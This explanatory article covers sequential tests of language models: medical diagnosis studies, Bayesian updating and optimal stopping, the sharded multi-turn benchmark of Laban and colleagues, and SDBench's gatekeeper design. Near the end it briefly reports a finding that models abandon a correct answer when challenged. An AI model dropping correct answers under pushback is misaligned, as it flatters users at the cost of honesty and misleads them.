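# Testing AI systems with evidence that arrives in steps

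## Evidence that arrives in steps, and what good reasoning does with it

Researchers measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. Most benchmarks are full-information tests, which give the model every relevant fact in one prompt. A sequential test releases the facts in steps, either on a fixed schedule or when the model asks for them. Such tests matter because people now use language models, the systems behind chatbots, for work that starts with incomplete information. A patient may mention only one symptom, or a legal client may leave out the letter that decides the case. Whoever handles the problem has to ask for the missing facts, judge when there are enough of them, and give up a favoured explanation when a later fact counts against it. Medical researchers have studied these skills in people for decades, and in the 1940s statisticians worked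 out how an ideal reasoner would decide when to stop gathering evidence.

### One patient, two versions

Nendaz, Raetzo and colleagues (2000), in *Teaching Diagnostic Skills*, presented the same patient in two ways to medical students, residents and general internists in Geneva. In the complete version, a 26-year-old man is coughing up blood and has increasing difficulty breathing. He travelled through the United States four months ago, uses heroin regularly and has lost ten kilograms in two months, without fever. His physical examination is normal except that his testicles are moderately asymmetric. His blood count is normal, and a chest X-ray shows nodules of one to four centimetres in both lungs. The diagnosis is testicular cancer that has spread to the lungs.

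The other version is one sentence long: a 26-year-old man comes to the office coughing up blood. Participants who received it wrote down one request for information at a time, along with the hypothesis it was meant to test, until they chose to stop. After each request, an investigator copied out the answer from the real patient's chart.

The complete version takes three decisions away from the reader. Someone else has already decided what to ask, and that choice is a clue, since a mention of the testicles in a case about coughing gives away much of the answer. The reader also doesn't have to decide when to stop, because the text ends, or whether to revise an earlier answer, because they don't commit to one until they have all the facts.

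Participants did much better without those decisions. Across this case and a second one, about a young woman whose cough came from chronic sinusitis, 72% of participants given the complete version named the right diagnosis, compared with 44% of those who started from the complaint. This difference of 28 percentage points is a full-sequential gap, which is the score with all the facts at once minus the score on the same cases when the facts arrive in steps. The gap remained among experienced doctors, with internists falling from 100% to 59% and students from 36% to 10%.

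Ignorance of the disease can't explain the internists' result, because every internist who read a complete version solved it. People also didn't ask too few questions. In the lung case, they collected an average of 19 findings, more than the 12 in the complete version, but their 19 included fewer than seven of those 12. Participants who reached the diagnosis had obtained an average of 2.9 of the case's three critical findings, compared with 1.75 for those who missed it.

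The test itself probably accounts for part of the gap. Several internists "admitted" the man to hospital as soon as they saw how badly his lungs were affected, and pursued the diagnosis no further. In a clinic, that is a defensible stopping point (the step at which a reasoner stops gathering evidence and acts), but the scoring rule counted any protocol without a final diagnosis as wrong. Nendaz and colleagues also acknowledge that two cases are too few to show how large the gap would be in general.

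### Who releases the facts, and whether an answer is final

The meaning of a score on a sequential test depends mostly on whether a schedule or the model controls the release of facts, and on whether the model can take back an answer.

Benchmark designers have given AI models medical cases like the Geneva ones, again letting the reasoner choose what information to request. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into encounters that begin with a two- or three-sentence summary. The model asks questions and orders tests, and a second language model, which has the full case file, responds. The model may give a diagnosis only once. Nori and colleagues argue that vignettes that give all the information at once risk overstating a model's competence, because they hide whether it orders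 tests indiscriminately or clings to early hypotheses.

The tester can instead release evidence on a schedule. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, showed students the patient's history, the physical examination and the laboratory results on successive screens, and asked for one diagnosis at the end. Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues (2017) let clinicians request further rounds of information and change their leading diagnosis when a finding went against it. The remaining design splits a complete problem into pieces, called shards, and releases one per turn, and the model may answer at any turn.

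| Who releases the facts | Answer | Example | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Final | Al Essa and colleagues | How well the reasoner weighs facts that everyone receives |
| Schedule | Revisable | One shard per turn | Weighing, plus how early the reasoner commits and whether it recovers |
| Reasoner | Final | Nendaz and colleagues; Nori and colleagues | Choice of questions, stopping point and weighing, all mixed together |
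| Reasoner | Revisable | Krupat and colleagues | Choice of questions, persistence and willingness to switch |

When evidence arrives on a schedule, every model gets the same evidence, so a wrong final answer suggests that the model weighed it badly. But the test doesn't show whether the model would have thought to ask for that evidence. When the model chooses what to ask, different models end up with different evidence, and a wrong answer may come from a poor question or from misreading a good reply. To tell which, testers need a record of the critical findings the model obtained, like the one the Geneva investigators kept.

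The meaning of an early answer depends on whether the model can revise it. A model that gets only one, final diagnosis can't use the remaining facts if it answers early. When revision is allowed, an early answer may only report the diagnosis the model currently favours, and it carries no penalty unless the scoring rule imposes one.

### Premature closure

Premature closure is an error in which a doctor accepts a diagnosis early and stops considering alternatives too soon. Premature commitment is the same error in any field, where someone settles on an answer before the evidence is sufficient.

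The idea comes from research on diagnostic error. Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985), in *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, asked physicians, residents and students to write complete problem lists from three case abstracts, and often found premature closure. In 2005, Graber and colleagues classified 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine identified through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. According to the summary in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, faults of reasoning or knowledge contributed to three quarters of the errors, and premature closure was the most common of these faults.

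Work of this kind reasons backwards from known mistakes. Premature closure is hard to measure this way, though easy to infer, because a reviewer who knows the right diagnosis can nearly always find a point where the doctor should have kept looking. The experiment by Al Essa and colleagues tried to observe it directly. They gave 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates 12 cases, some with a salient but misleading detail in the opening lines. In a case of liver cirrhosis, for example, the patient mentions an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier. With such details, mean accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The students also read faster, at 0.44 seconds per word instead of 0.49. If the misleading detail had made them weigh two hypotheses against each other, they should have read more slowly.

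This evidence is suggestive but limited, as the paper acknowledges. A student who reads on only to confirm a first guess would also speed up. The instructions told students to work as quickly as possible and that first impressions are often correct, which encourages the behaviour under study. Al Essa and colleagues also think premature closure results from confidence in a bad early hypothesis, so they would remedy it with knowledge of the diseases that resemble each other.

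Anchoring is an error related to premature closure. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* describes it as fixating on a hypothesis suggested by an early feature, at the expense of the whole situation. The two errors often occur together, but an anchored reasoner may gather every fact and give the later ones too little weight, while a reasoner who closes prematurely may weigh the facts so far correctly and stop too soon. To tell which error has occurred, one needs an account of how to weigh evidence correctly and when to stop gathering it.

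### Bayes' rule on a small example

Bayes' rule is the standard account of weighing. A reasoner starts with a hypothesis set, the explanations still considered possible, each with a probability called its prior. When a finding arrives, the reasoner multiplies each prior by the likelihood of the finding, which is the probability of seeing it if that explanation were true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the new probabilities:

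P(cause | finding) = P(finding | cause) × P(cause) / P(finding)

An invented problem has three possible causes, A, B and C, with priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first finding has likelihoods of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 under those causes. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.56, 0.12 and 0.03, which add up to 0.71, so the probability of A is now 0.56/0.71, or 79%. An available scan gives either a normal or an abnormal result, and a normal result has likelihoods of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6.

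| | Cause A | Cause B | Cause C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| After the first finding | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| Then, if the scan is normal | 35% | 53% | 11% |
| Then, if the scan is abnormal | 91% | 7% | 2% |

A normal scan would make cause B the most likely, but at only 53%, where the previous leading cause was at 79%. New evidence can correctly leave a reasoner less confident in its leading answer than it was before.

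### What a question is worth

The reasoner must separately decide whether to order the scan, without knowing what it will show. Given the first finding, the scan has a 22% chance of being normal and a 78% chance of being abnormal. Without the scan, the best answer is A, which is right 78.9% of the time. With the scan, the best answer is B if the result is normal (right 53.2% of the time) and A if it is abnormal (right 91.3% of the time), for an average accuracy of 82.8%.

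The scan therefore raises accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. If every wrong answer costs the same amount, the scan is worth ordering as long as its price is below 3.9% of that amount, or about $3,900 when an error costs $100,000. Evidence is useful for a decision only if it could change that decision, so the whole gain comes from the normal result. An abnormal scan raises confidence in A from 79% to 91%, which may be reassuring, but the answer would have been A anyway.

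The rule is simpler when gathering evidence carries no penalty. The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* give it as a basic theorem of expected utility that postponing a final decision is strictly better if the reasoner can first observe, without penalty, something that might change it. So if a test penalizes neither questions nor delay, the best policy is simply to ask for everything before answering.

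An inexpensive question can prevent a wrong diagnosis and save money on tests. Nori and colleagues describe a patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, who had swallowed hand sanitizer. Working from a plain prompt, OpenAI's model o3 fixed on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI and other expensive tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of simulated spending. The researchers also ran o3 inside an orchestrator, software that makes the model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom keeps a ranked list of hypotheses with probabilities. With the orchestrator, o3 asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, learned that the patient had swallowed some, confirmed it with a targeted test, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. The researchers picked this case by hand, so it shows how the orchestrator can help but not how often it does. They interpreted such cases as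 showing that the plainly prompted model ordered tests that were reasonable given its current hypotheses, rather than those that would reduce its uncertainty most per dollar.

### When to stop

The theory of when to stop a test began with a US Navy captain's complaint during the Second World War. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* retells the story from Friedman's memoirs. The Navy compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs, and statisticians' standard advice was to fix the number of firings in advance, say 1,000, and count the wins at the end. The captain objected that a seasoned ordnance officer would often see after a few hundred rounds that one design was plainly better. The economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis couldn't solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

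*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) founded the field of sequential analysis. After each observation, the experimenter accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, or makes another observation. In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the choice depends on how much more probable the data so far are under one hypothesis than under its rival. To keep the rates of false acceptance and false rejection at 5%, the experimenter continues until the data are about 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

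Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. The size of the saving was worked out precisely only recently. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, studied an idealised version in which evidence accumulates continuously. When the error rates for the two hypotheses are equal, sequential stopping cuts the average number of observations by between 36% and 75%, and by 51% when each error rate is 5%. The saving grows as the required accuracy rises. When the error rates are unequal, the 36% minimum no longer holds, and the saving can shrink to almost nothing under the less favourable hypothesis. This matters in medicine and law, where one kind of mistake is usually much worse than the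 other.

Wald's test fixes the error rates and minimises the number of observations. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) treats the more general problem of choosing among several actions when both wrong actions and further sampling incur losses. This form fits diagnosis. At each step, the reasoner compares the expected loss from answering now with the loss from making one more observation plus the expected loss from continuing optimally afterwards. With two hypotheses, the solution is a pair of probability thresholds, one for each hypothesis. The reasoner answers when either hypothesis reaches its threshold and gathers more evidence until then.

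The phrase "carrying on in the best way" matters because the value of the next item includes the value of any later items it makes useful. A simpler rule, which stops when the next item costs more than it is worth by itself, can stop too early. Suppose the scan is unavailable, but there are two cheap, independent blood tests, each three times as likely to be positive under cause B as under cause A. Leave cause C aside. One positive result moves the odds of A against B from 79:17 to 79:51, and A still leads. Neither test can change the answer alone, so each is worth nothing by itself. Two positive results move the odds to 79:153, so B leads. The pair may be well worth ordering, but a reasoner who looks only one test ahead will never order either.

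Applying any of this requires probabilities that are seldom known in real cases. Nori and colleagues trace Bayesian computer systems for sequential diagnosis back to the 1960s. Some reached expert level in fields such as kidney disease, but few hospitals adopted them because specialists had to supply the probabilities linking each finding to each disease. This is less of a problem when testing AI models, because a designer who invents the cases can choose the probabilities and then compute what an ideal reasoner would believe and ask at every step. With cases from real archives, the standard is more reliable for judging which way a good reasoner's beliefs should change than for judging exactly how much.

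### An early wrong guess is not in itself an error

Suppose a model answers A with 79% confidence after the first finding. The scan then comes back normal, the model switches to B, and B is correct. The first answer was wrong, but the reasoning behind it was faultless. Scoring that answer as a failure would penalise the model for not knowing the result of a scan nobody had done yet.

If the scan costs more than 3.9% of the loss from an error, the best policy is to answer A at once, at 79% probability, and accept being wrong about one time in five. An early wrong answer therefore counts as premature commitment only if more evidence was still available and worth obtaining, or if the model stuck to A after the scan came back normal. The measured rate of premature answers depends heavily on whether a test's scoring makes this distinction.

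### The order of the same evidence should not change the final belief

If the normal scan comes first instead, cause B leads immediately at 52%, with A at 26% and C at 22%. The other finding then moves B to 53%, A to 35% and C to 11%. Someone who saw the findings in this order would not have favoured A after either one, but would still end with the same probabilities as in the original order, because multiplication gives the same product in any order.

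The economics paper *Divisible Updating* studies a closely related property called divisibility, which requires a reasoner to reach the same belief whether the evidence arrives all at once or in pieces. It shows that any departure from Bayes' rule must violate at least one of the paper's axioms, which include divisibility and the requirement that the average expected revision be zero. *Pseudo-Bayesian updating* (Zhao, 2022) sets a weaker requirement for qualitative information of the form "this event is at least as likely as that one". It requires that order make no difference, but only when the pieces of information neither reinforce nor contradict each other.

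For sequential tests, this means that an ideal reasoner has a full-sequential gap of zero when the facts arrive on a schedule and it answers after the last one. It then has the same evidence as if it had received everything at once, so any gap comes from a fault in the reasoner or in how the designer divided the case into steps. When the model must ask for facts, even an ideal reasoner can show a gap, because it will sensibly choose not to ask for some expensive ones.

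Two conditions apply. If findings are related, as fever and a raised pulse are, the reasoner must judge the likelihood of the later one given the earlier one. The order of the findings must also carry no information of its own. If a client mentions a dismissal letter only at the end of an interview, the delay may itself be informative.

The experiment by Al Essa and colleagues gives weaker support than its headline suggests for the common claim that people violate order invariance. Accuracy was 0.11 when the misleading detail came at the start and 0.17 when it came at the end, but the difference was not statistically significant.

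### Nobody should expect to change their mind in a particular direction

In the example, the reasoner at 79% for cause A knows that the scan has a 78% chance of raising that figure to 91% and a 22% chance of lowering it to 35%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 79%, the same as the current figure. A reasoner can therefore sometimes predict the likely direction of the next revision, but cannot consistently expect a rise or a fall on average, because a reasoner who expected one should already have revised the figure.

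Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the rule with the confessor Friedrich Spee's account of witch trials. Accusers took a woman's flight as proof of guilt, but they also held it against her if she stayed, saying the devil had detained her. Her behavior could not be evidence of guilt if the opposite behavior would also have counted toward guilt. A model makes the same mistake if it reads both a normal and an abnormal scan as support for its first diagnosis. Running the same case twice, once with each result, would reveal this.

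Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a statistical test that doesn't require knowing the likelihoods. They measure movement by the squared change in a probability p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p). For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For cause A in the example, both are 0.054. A reasoner whose beliefs swing widely while its uncertainty hardly falls is overreacting, and one that grows very confident with little movement is also suspect. The equality holds only on average, so a single conversation is weak evidence, and tests of how models revise their beliefs need many cases.

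They also need cases that resemble what the model has reason to expect. A designer who knows the answers and has picked cases with misleading openings can predict that the answer a good reasoner favours at first will come to look less likely. The reasoner can't predict this unless someone has told it how the cases were chosen. Nori and colleagues note that the journal selects its cases for difficulty and teaching value, and that none of the patients turns out to be healthy. A model with sound expectations about ordinary patients would therefore start such cases too confident in common diseases and revise in a predictable direction, even if it updated correctly at every step.

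## Splitting a complete problem into pieces

To measure a full-sequential gap, a tester needs the same problem in two versions, one complete and one in pieces. The Geneva researchers did this for two patients. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found a way to do it for hundreds of existing benchmark problems, and tested 15 language models on them. On average, the models kept only 61% of their full-information score when the problems came in pieces. Several later tests reuse the method. The final version of the paper (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) won a best paper award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's page on the paper.

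### From one problem to five shards

The paper's example comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. Eight snowballs melt every hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

To convert a problem, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o first marks the segments of the text that each carry one piece of information. Laban and colleagues discard any problem with fewer than three segments. The model then rewrites each segment as something a person might type in a chat and puts the request first. The snowball question, which ends the original text, becomes the opening shard: "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?"

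| Shard | What it adds | Best answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question | None possible |
| 2 | The opponent is his sister | None possible |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | None possible |
| 4 | He needs 60 | 3 hours |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours |

After four shards the problem looks complete, and three hours is the right answer to it. The fifth shard makes that answer wrong.

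Laban and colleagues then check automatically that the rewriting has lost nothing. They run the original problem ten times, the shards as a single list ten times, and the same list ten times in shuffled order, with the opening shard kept in place. They keep the problem only if both the ordered and shuffled lists score at least 80% of the original's score. Finally, people read every surviving set of shards and edit or reject those that sound unnatural. Preparing 100 problems takes about three hours of human work.

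The shuffled list tests whether any shard other than the first refers to another in a way that fixes their order. "He needs 60" passes, but "and he needs three times that" would fail because "that" refers to an amount in an earlier shard.

### The simulated conversation

GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, plays the user and is given the full set of shards. It opens with the request, then reveals at most one more shard per turn, choosing whichever best fits what the tested model has just written and rewording it slightly. If the tested model asks whether any snowballs melt, the simulated user can reply with the melting rate. A good question can bring a fact out sooner but has no other benefit, because every fact comes out eventually if the conversation continues. In this respect the test is close to one with a fixed schedule, so an ideal reasoner would show no gap.

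The tested model gets no warning that the request is incomplete. It receives only the background information that the task requires, such as the layout of a database.

GPT-4o-mini also sorts each reply, under a separate prompt, into one of seven kinds, including clarification, refusal, hedging, discussion and answer attempt. If the reply is an answer attempt, GPT-4o-mini uses another prompt to extract the answer, such as a number or a block of code, and a task-specific evaluator scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or no shards are left. Otherwise, the simulated user reveals another shard. In a manual check, Laban and colleagues found that errors in this process disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2% of conversations.

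A conversation's score is the score of its best attempt, so a reasonable early guess doesn't lower it. A model that answers "three hours" after the fourth shard loses nothing if it answers "five hours" after the fifth. A model gets one attempt at the complete problem, but up to five when the problem is split into five shards. The conversation also stops once the model answers correctly, so it can't later change a right answer to a wrong one. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that these rules favour the sequential version, which makes a large drop in its scores harder to dismiss.

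The ending rule can penalize a careful model, though, because nothing marks the last shard as the last. If the model responds to it with another question, it gets no reply, and it scores zero if it hasn't attempted an answer by then. Some of the measured gap may therefore arise because models can't tell whether the evidence is complete. A closing line such as "that's everything" would remove that uncertainty.

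### Ruling out lost information

Laban and colleagues compare three conditions:

- **FULL** gives the model the original problem in one prompt.
- **CONCAT** gives it all the shards in one prompt, as a bulleted list, with an instruction to take every point into account.
- **SHARDED** gives it the shards over several turns, as described above.

CONCAT helps show whether scores drop from FULL to SHARDED because the rewriting blurred a number or left out a condition, making the problem unsolvable. It presents the same rewritten shards together, so a missing fact would lower its scores too. Across the 15 models, CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores. Since that drop is only about 5%, lost information and clumsy wording can't explain much of the 39% drop from FULL to SHARDED.

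The 95.1% figure applies only to the problems in the test, not to sharding in general, because the automatic check had already removed problems that became much harder as a list. Rewording also lowers weaker models' scores more. OLMo-2-13B, a small open model from the research institute AI2, kept 86.5% of its FULL score under CONCAT. For such models, the gap between CONCAT and SHARDED is the fairer measure of how much the conversation lowers scores.

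The choice of baseline can even reverse a conclusion. *SCB* (2026), a benchmark for models that converse in speech, uses the same three conditions. OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime scored 76.6% in SHARDED, which is higher than its 70.0% in FULL but 5 points lower than its 81.6% in CONCAT. The rewritten problems were evidently easier for it to follow, and spreading them over several turns lowered its score. Three other commercial systems scored between 15 and 25 points lower in SHARDED than in CONCAT.

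### Fifteen models on six tasks

Laban and colleagues converted 600 problems, between 90 and 120 for each of six tasks. Four tasks have answers that are right or wrong: writing a Python function, writing a database query, writing the commands that operate other software, and solving an arithmetic problem. The other two tasks, which receive a score from 0 to 100, are captioning a table and summarising about twenty documents with citations. The models ranged from Llama 3.1-8B, small enough to run on a single graphics card, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest available. With three conditions and ten runs of each problem, the experiment produced more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000.

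Averaging the published scores over the models gives the following picture.

| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Software commands | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Arithmetic | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Scores were lower in SHARDED than in FULL for 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. The exception was Cohere's Command A on table captions, where the score rose only from 27.7 to 27.9. Scores on database queries fell the most, by 52 points.

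Scoring well on complete problems did little to protect a model from losing points when the problems were split. On software commands, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8 to 36.3, while Command A fell only from 98.5 to 72.0. Two of the models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they reply. They kept 64% and 61% of their FULL scores, about the same as the rest.

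The headline drop of 39% is relative. Laban and colleagues divide the SHARDED score by the FULL score for each model and task, and these ratios average 61%. Low-scoring tasks therefore count as much as high-scoring ones. For example, Claude 3 Haiku's summary score fell 10 points, from 11.6 to 1.6, which counts as an 86% loss.

The introduction to the same paper gives a different result: an average of 90% with complete instructions and 65% in conversation, a drop of 25 points. Part of the mismatch is a matter of units, since 25 points is 28% of 90. The rest is harder to explain, because the published scores average about 67 and 40, not 90 and 65. That is a drop of 27 points, or 40% of the starting score. The seven strongest models did average about 90% on the four right-or-wrong tasks with complete instructions, but they averaged between 51% and 63% on the same tasks in SHARDED. The 39% figure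 agrees with the detailed results and is the one to use, along with a full-sequential gap of about 27 points.

### Aptitude and unreliability

An average can fall because a model has become unable to solve some problems, or because it now solves them only some of the time. To separate these, Laban and colleagues run each problem N times (ten in the main experiment) and compute three numbers from the scores S₁ to S_N:

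Average performance: P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

Aptitude: A = 90th percentile of the scores

Unreliability: U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. All three metrics are calculated for each problem, then averaged over problems.

Suppose a model captions the same table ten times from a complete prompt and scores 80, 80, 85, 85, 90, 90, 90, 90, 95 and 95. Its average is 88, its aptitude is 95, and its unreliability is 95 − 80 = 15. When it gets the same facts in shards, it scores 30, 30, 50, 60, 70, 70, 80, 80, 90 and 90. Its average is now 65, its aptitude is 90, and its unreliability is 90 − 30 = 60. The average has dropped by 23 points, but aptitude has dropped by only 5.

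In the real results, aptitude fell by 16% on average from FULL to SHARDED, while unreliability rose by 112%. Aptitude went from about 76 to 65 points, and unreliability from about 24 to 50. Aptitude minus unreliability gives the score of a bad run, which fell from about 53 to 15.

Unreliability rose by 112% on average, but the rise differed greatly between strong and weak models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unreliability rose from 13 on complete problems to 50 in conversation, while Llama 3.1-8B's was already high at 49 and rose only to 56. Stronger models were generally more consistent in FULL, but this advantage almost disappeared in SHARDED.

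Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly lose reliability rather than ability. That conclusion depends partly on how the measures behave when answers are simply right or wrong, as they are in four of the six tasks. Each run then scores 0 or 100, so a model that solves a problem in eight runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does a model that solves it in two. Aptitude would stay at 100 even if a model went from solving a problem every time to solving it one time in five, which for someone who asks once is a loss of ability in any ordinary sense. The data show that models could still reach most of the answers on some runs, so the facts in the conversation were sufficient, but not that the models remained about as able to combine those facts.

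The distinction helps users decide what to do after a failed conversation. Trying again can work because good runs still happen, whereas it would be pointless if aptitude had collapsed. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to have the model collect everything they have told it so far, then to paste the result into a new conversation.

### Two pieces are enough

Few people reveal one tiny fact per message, so the drop might come from splitting problems into unnaturally small pieces. To test this, Laban and colleagues took 31 problems with eight shards each and merged the shards to make versions with one to eight pieces, all containing the same facts. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

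| Pieces | GPT-4o aptitude | GPT-4o unreliability | GPT-4o-mini aptitude | GPT-4o-mini unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 19 | 90 | 32 |
| 2 | 87 | 49 | 68 | 45 |
| 4 | 91 | 65 | 74 | 58 |
| 6 | 87 | 62 | 68 | 59 |
| 8 | 90 | 71 | 69 | 56 |

Most of the harm appears as soon as a problem is split into two pieces. Laban and colleagues infer that the size of the pieces makes little difference, and that only giving everything at once restores reliability. The jump from one piece to two supports the advice to give everything at once, but the claim about size is too strong for GPT-4o, because its unreliability rose by another 22 points between two pieces and eight. The problems in this test also had eight shards, while most in the main experiment have three to five. Laban and colleagues point out in the final version that half of an eight-shard problem is already complicated, which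 may be why two pieces did so much harm. With simpler problems, the decline might be more gradual.

The test also shows that long conversations don't cause the problem. It can occur with only two messages, and apart from the summaries, most of the tasks fit within 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), far less than these models can handle.

Dividing a task into turns does not always hurt performance, either. Laban and colleagues tried a seventh task, translating ten-sentence German documents into English, with two new sentences per turn. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 in FULL and 42.1 in SHARDED, and GPT-4o rose from 35.9 to 40.9. Each new German sentence adds to the translation without changing the earlier part, whereas the melting rate in the snowball problem changes the whole answer. Laban and colleagues therefore expect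 a drop mainly in tasks where the model has to produce something new, the request has several conditions, and each condition can alter the entire solution. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), which studies users who change their minds, supports this explanation with its finding that repeating turns without changing the request left accuracy about the same.

### Removing the randomness

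A language model generates text by repeatedly picking the next token at random from a list of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable token. If unreliability came only from this randomness, setting the temperature to zero should eliminate it.

Laban and colleagues separately varied the temperatures of the tested model and the simulated user. The figures below measure unreliability, so lower is better.

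| Condition | GPT-4o-mini at 1.0 | GPT-4o-mini at 0 | GPT-4o at 1.0 | GPT-4o at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | 16.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 2.8 |
| CONCAT | 20.2 | 9.5 | 20.2 | 5.8 |
| SHARDED, user at 1.0 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 31.8 |
| SHARDED, user at 0 | 38.5 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 29.7 |

Lowering the temperature mostly closes the gap between good and bad runs when the whole problem is in one prompt. In conversation, good and bad runs remained about 30 points apart even with both temperatures at zero.

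This is surprising because two deterministic programs should produce the same conversation every time, but commercial models still vary slightly at a temperature of zero. Although a changed word rarely matters in a single reply, in a conversation it can alter what the simulated user reveals next, which alters the following reply, and the differences between runs grow. Part of the measured unreliability therefore comes from the simulated user, whose behaviour also varies. GPT-4o-mini's figure fell from 49.8 to 38.5 when only the simulated user's temperature changed.

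### Newer models

All 15 models are now old. In February 2026, Laban's team repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. The largest improvement was in Python, where some models lost only 10 to 20%, compared with an average of about 30% in the original experiment, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 16% in that experiment.

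The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the new figure as a comparison with CONCAT, while the 39% is relative to FULL. Measured against CONCAT, the original drop would be about 36%, and the improvement would be 3 percentage points instead of 6.

Later in 2026, other groups found gaps with the same method, though mostly on different tasks or with small models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, measured drops of at least 31% in five small open models before training them to improve. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, replaced writing tasks with questions that require several linked facts, such as the birthplace of a film's director. They split 750 of these questions into shards, allowing later shards to refer back to earlier ones, and tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.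 When the models had to answer from memory, scores fell by 17% from FULL to SHARDED.

Handa and Azad also let the models search a collection of documents at every turn. This adds another way to fail, because a vague message makes a poor search query. The loss was 11.7% when the software searched with everything the user had written so far, and 16.3% when it used only the latest message. Unreliability rose by 47% with search, less than half the increase in the original experiment. The search method that did best with complete questions also lost the most points in conversation, a weakness that a ranking based only on complete questions would not have shown.

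These smaller drops don't show that newer models have solved the problem. The ten models include several old ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B, and the answers are a few words long. Laban and colleagues had predicted that performance would drop less on tasks of this kind than on writing code or reports.

The most recent evidence on whether such failures last comes from *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which repeated 50 published findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 and fitted a trend to each finding. By the end of September 2026, 22 findings had expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained. These include two other weaknesses that could matter in a long conversation: missing facts in the middle of a long text, and abandoning a correct answer when challenged. Trouble with multi-turn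 instructions is among 17 findings that have weakened but not disappeared. The paper doesn't show how much the problem has shrunk on Laban's six tasks, for which the February rerun is still the most recent figure.

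## Making the model ask for the evidence

In a sharded conversation, the model receives the facts whether or not it asks for them. Other tests release only what the model requests. The best-known example is Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), which Nori and colleagues introduced in June 2025 and built from the 304 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases mentioned earlier.

### Three actions and a gatekeeper

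One SDBench case opens with a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around her tonsils. Antimicrobial drugs haven't relieved her symptoms. On each turn, the model can ask questions about her history or physical examination, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

OpenAI's o4-mini acts as the gatekeeper, the model that holds the case file, under rules that physicians devised. It reports only what a clinician could learn from the particular question or test, and it never interprets a result. It withholds a scan until the model being tested orders one. If a finding would prove a disease by itself, the gatekeeper discloses it only in reply to the exact test for it. It also rejects vague requests, so the tested model must order a complete blood count, not "blood work". Otherwise, an unrequested detail, such as the testicular finding in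 the Geneva lung case, could give away the answer.

### Why the gatekeeper invents findings

A published case covers only what the patient's own doctors asked and ordered. In pilot runs, physicians and models made many requests for details that the case didn't contain, and the gatekeeper answered "Not Available". That reply was a clue, because if the doctors who solved the case never ordered a certain scan, the scan probably doesn't matter. A model could work toward the answer by noticing which requests produced real results. The reply also discouraged sensible lines of inquiry that the original doctors happened not to follow.

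Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent a result consistent with the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. A panel of physicians then reviewed 508 gatekeeper replies, covering both real and invented results, for leaked clues, results nobody had requested, and interpretations. They flagged eight as potentially problematic but agreed after discussion that none had leaked the diagnosis.

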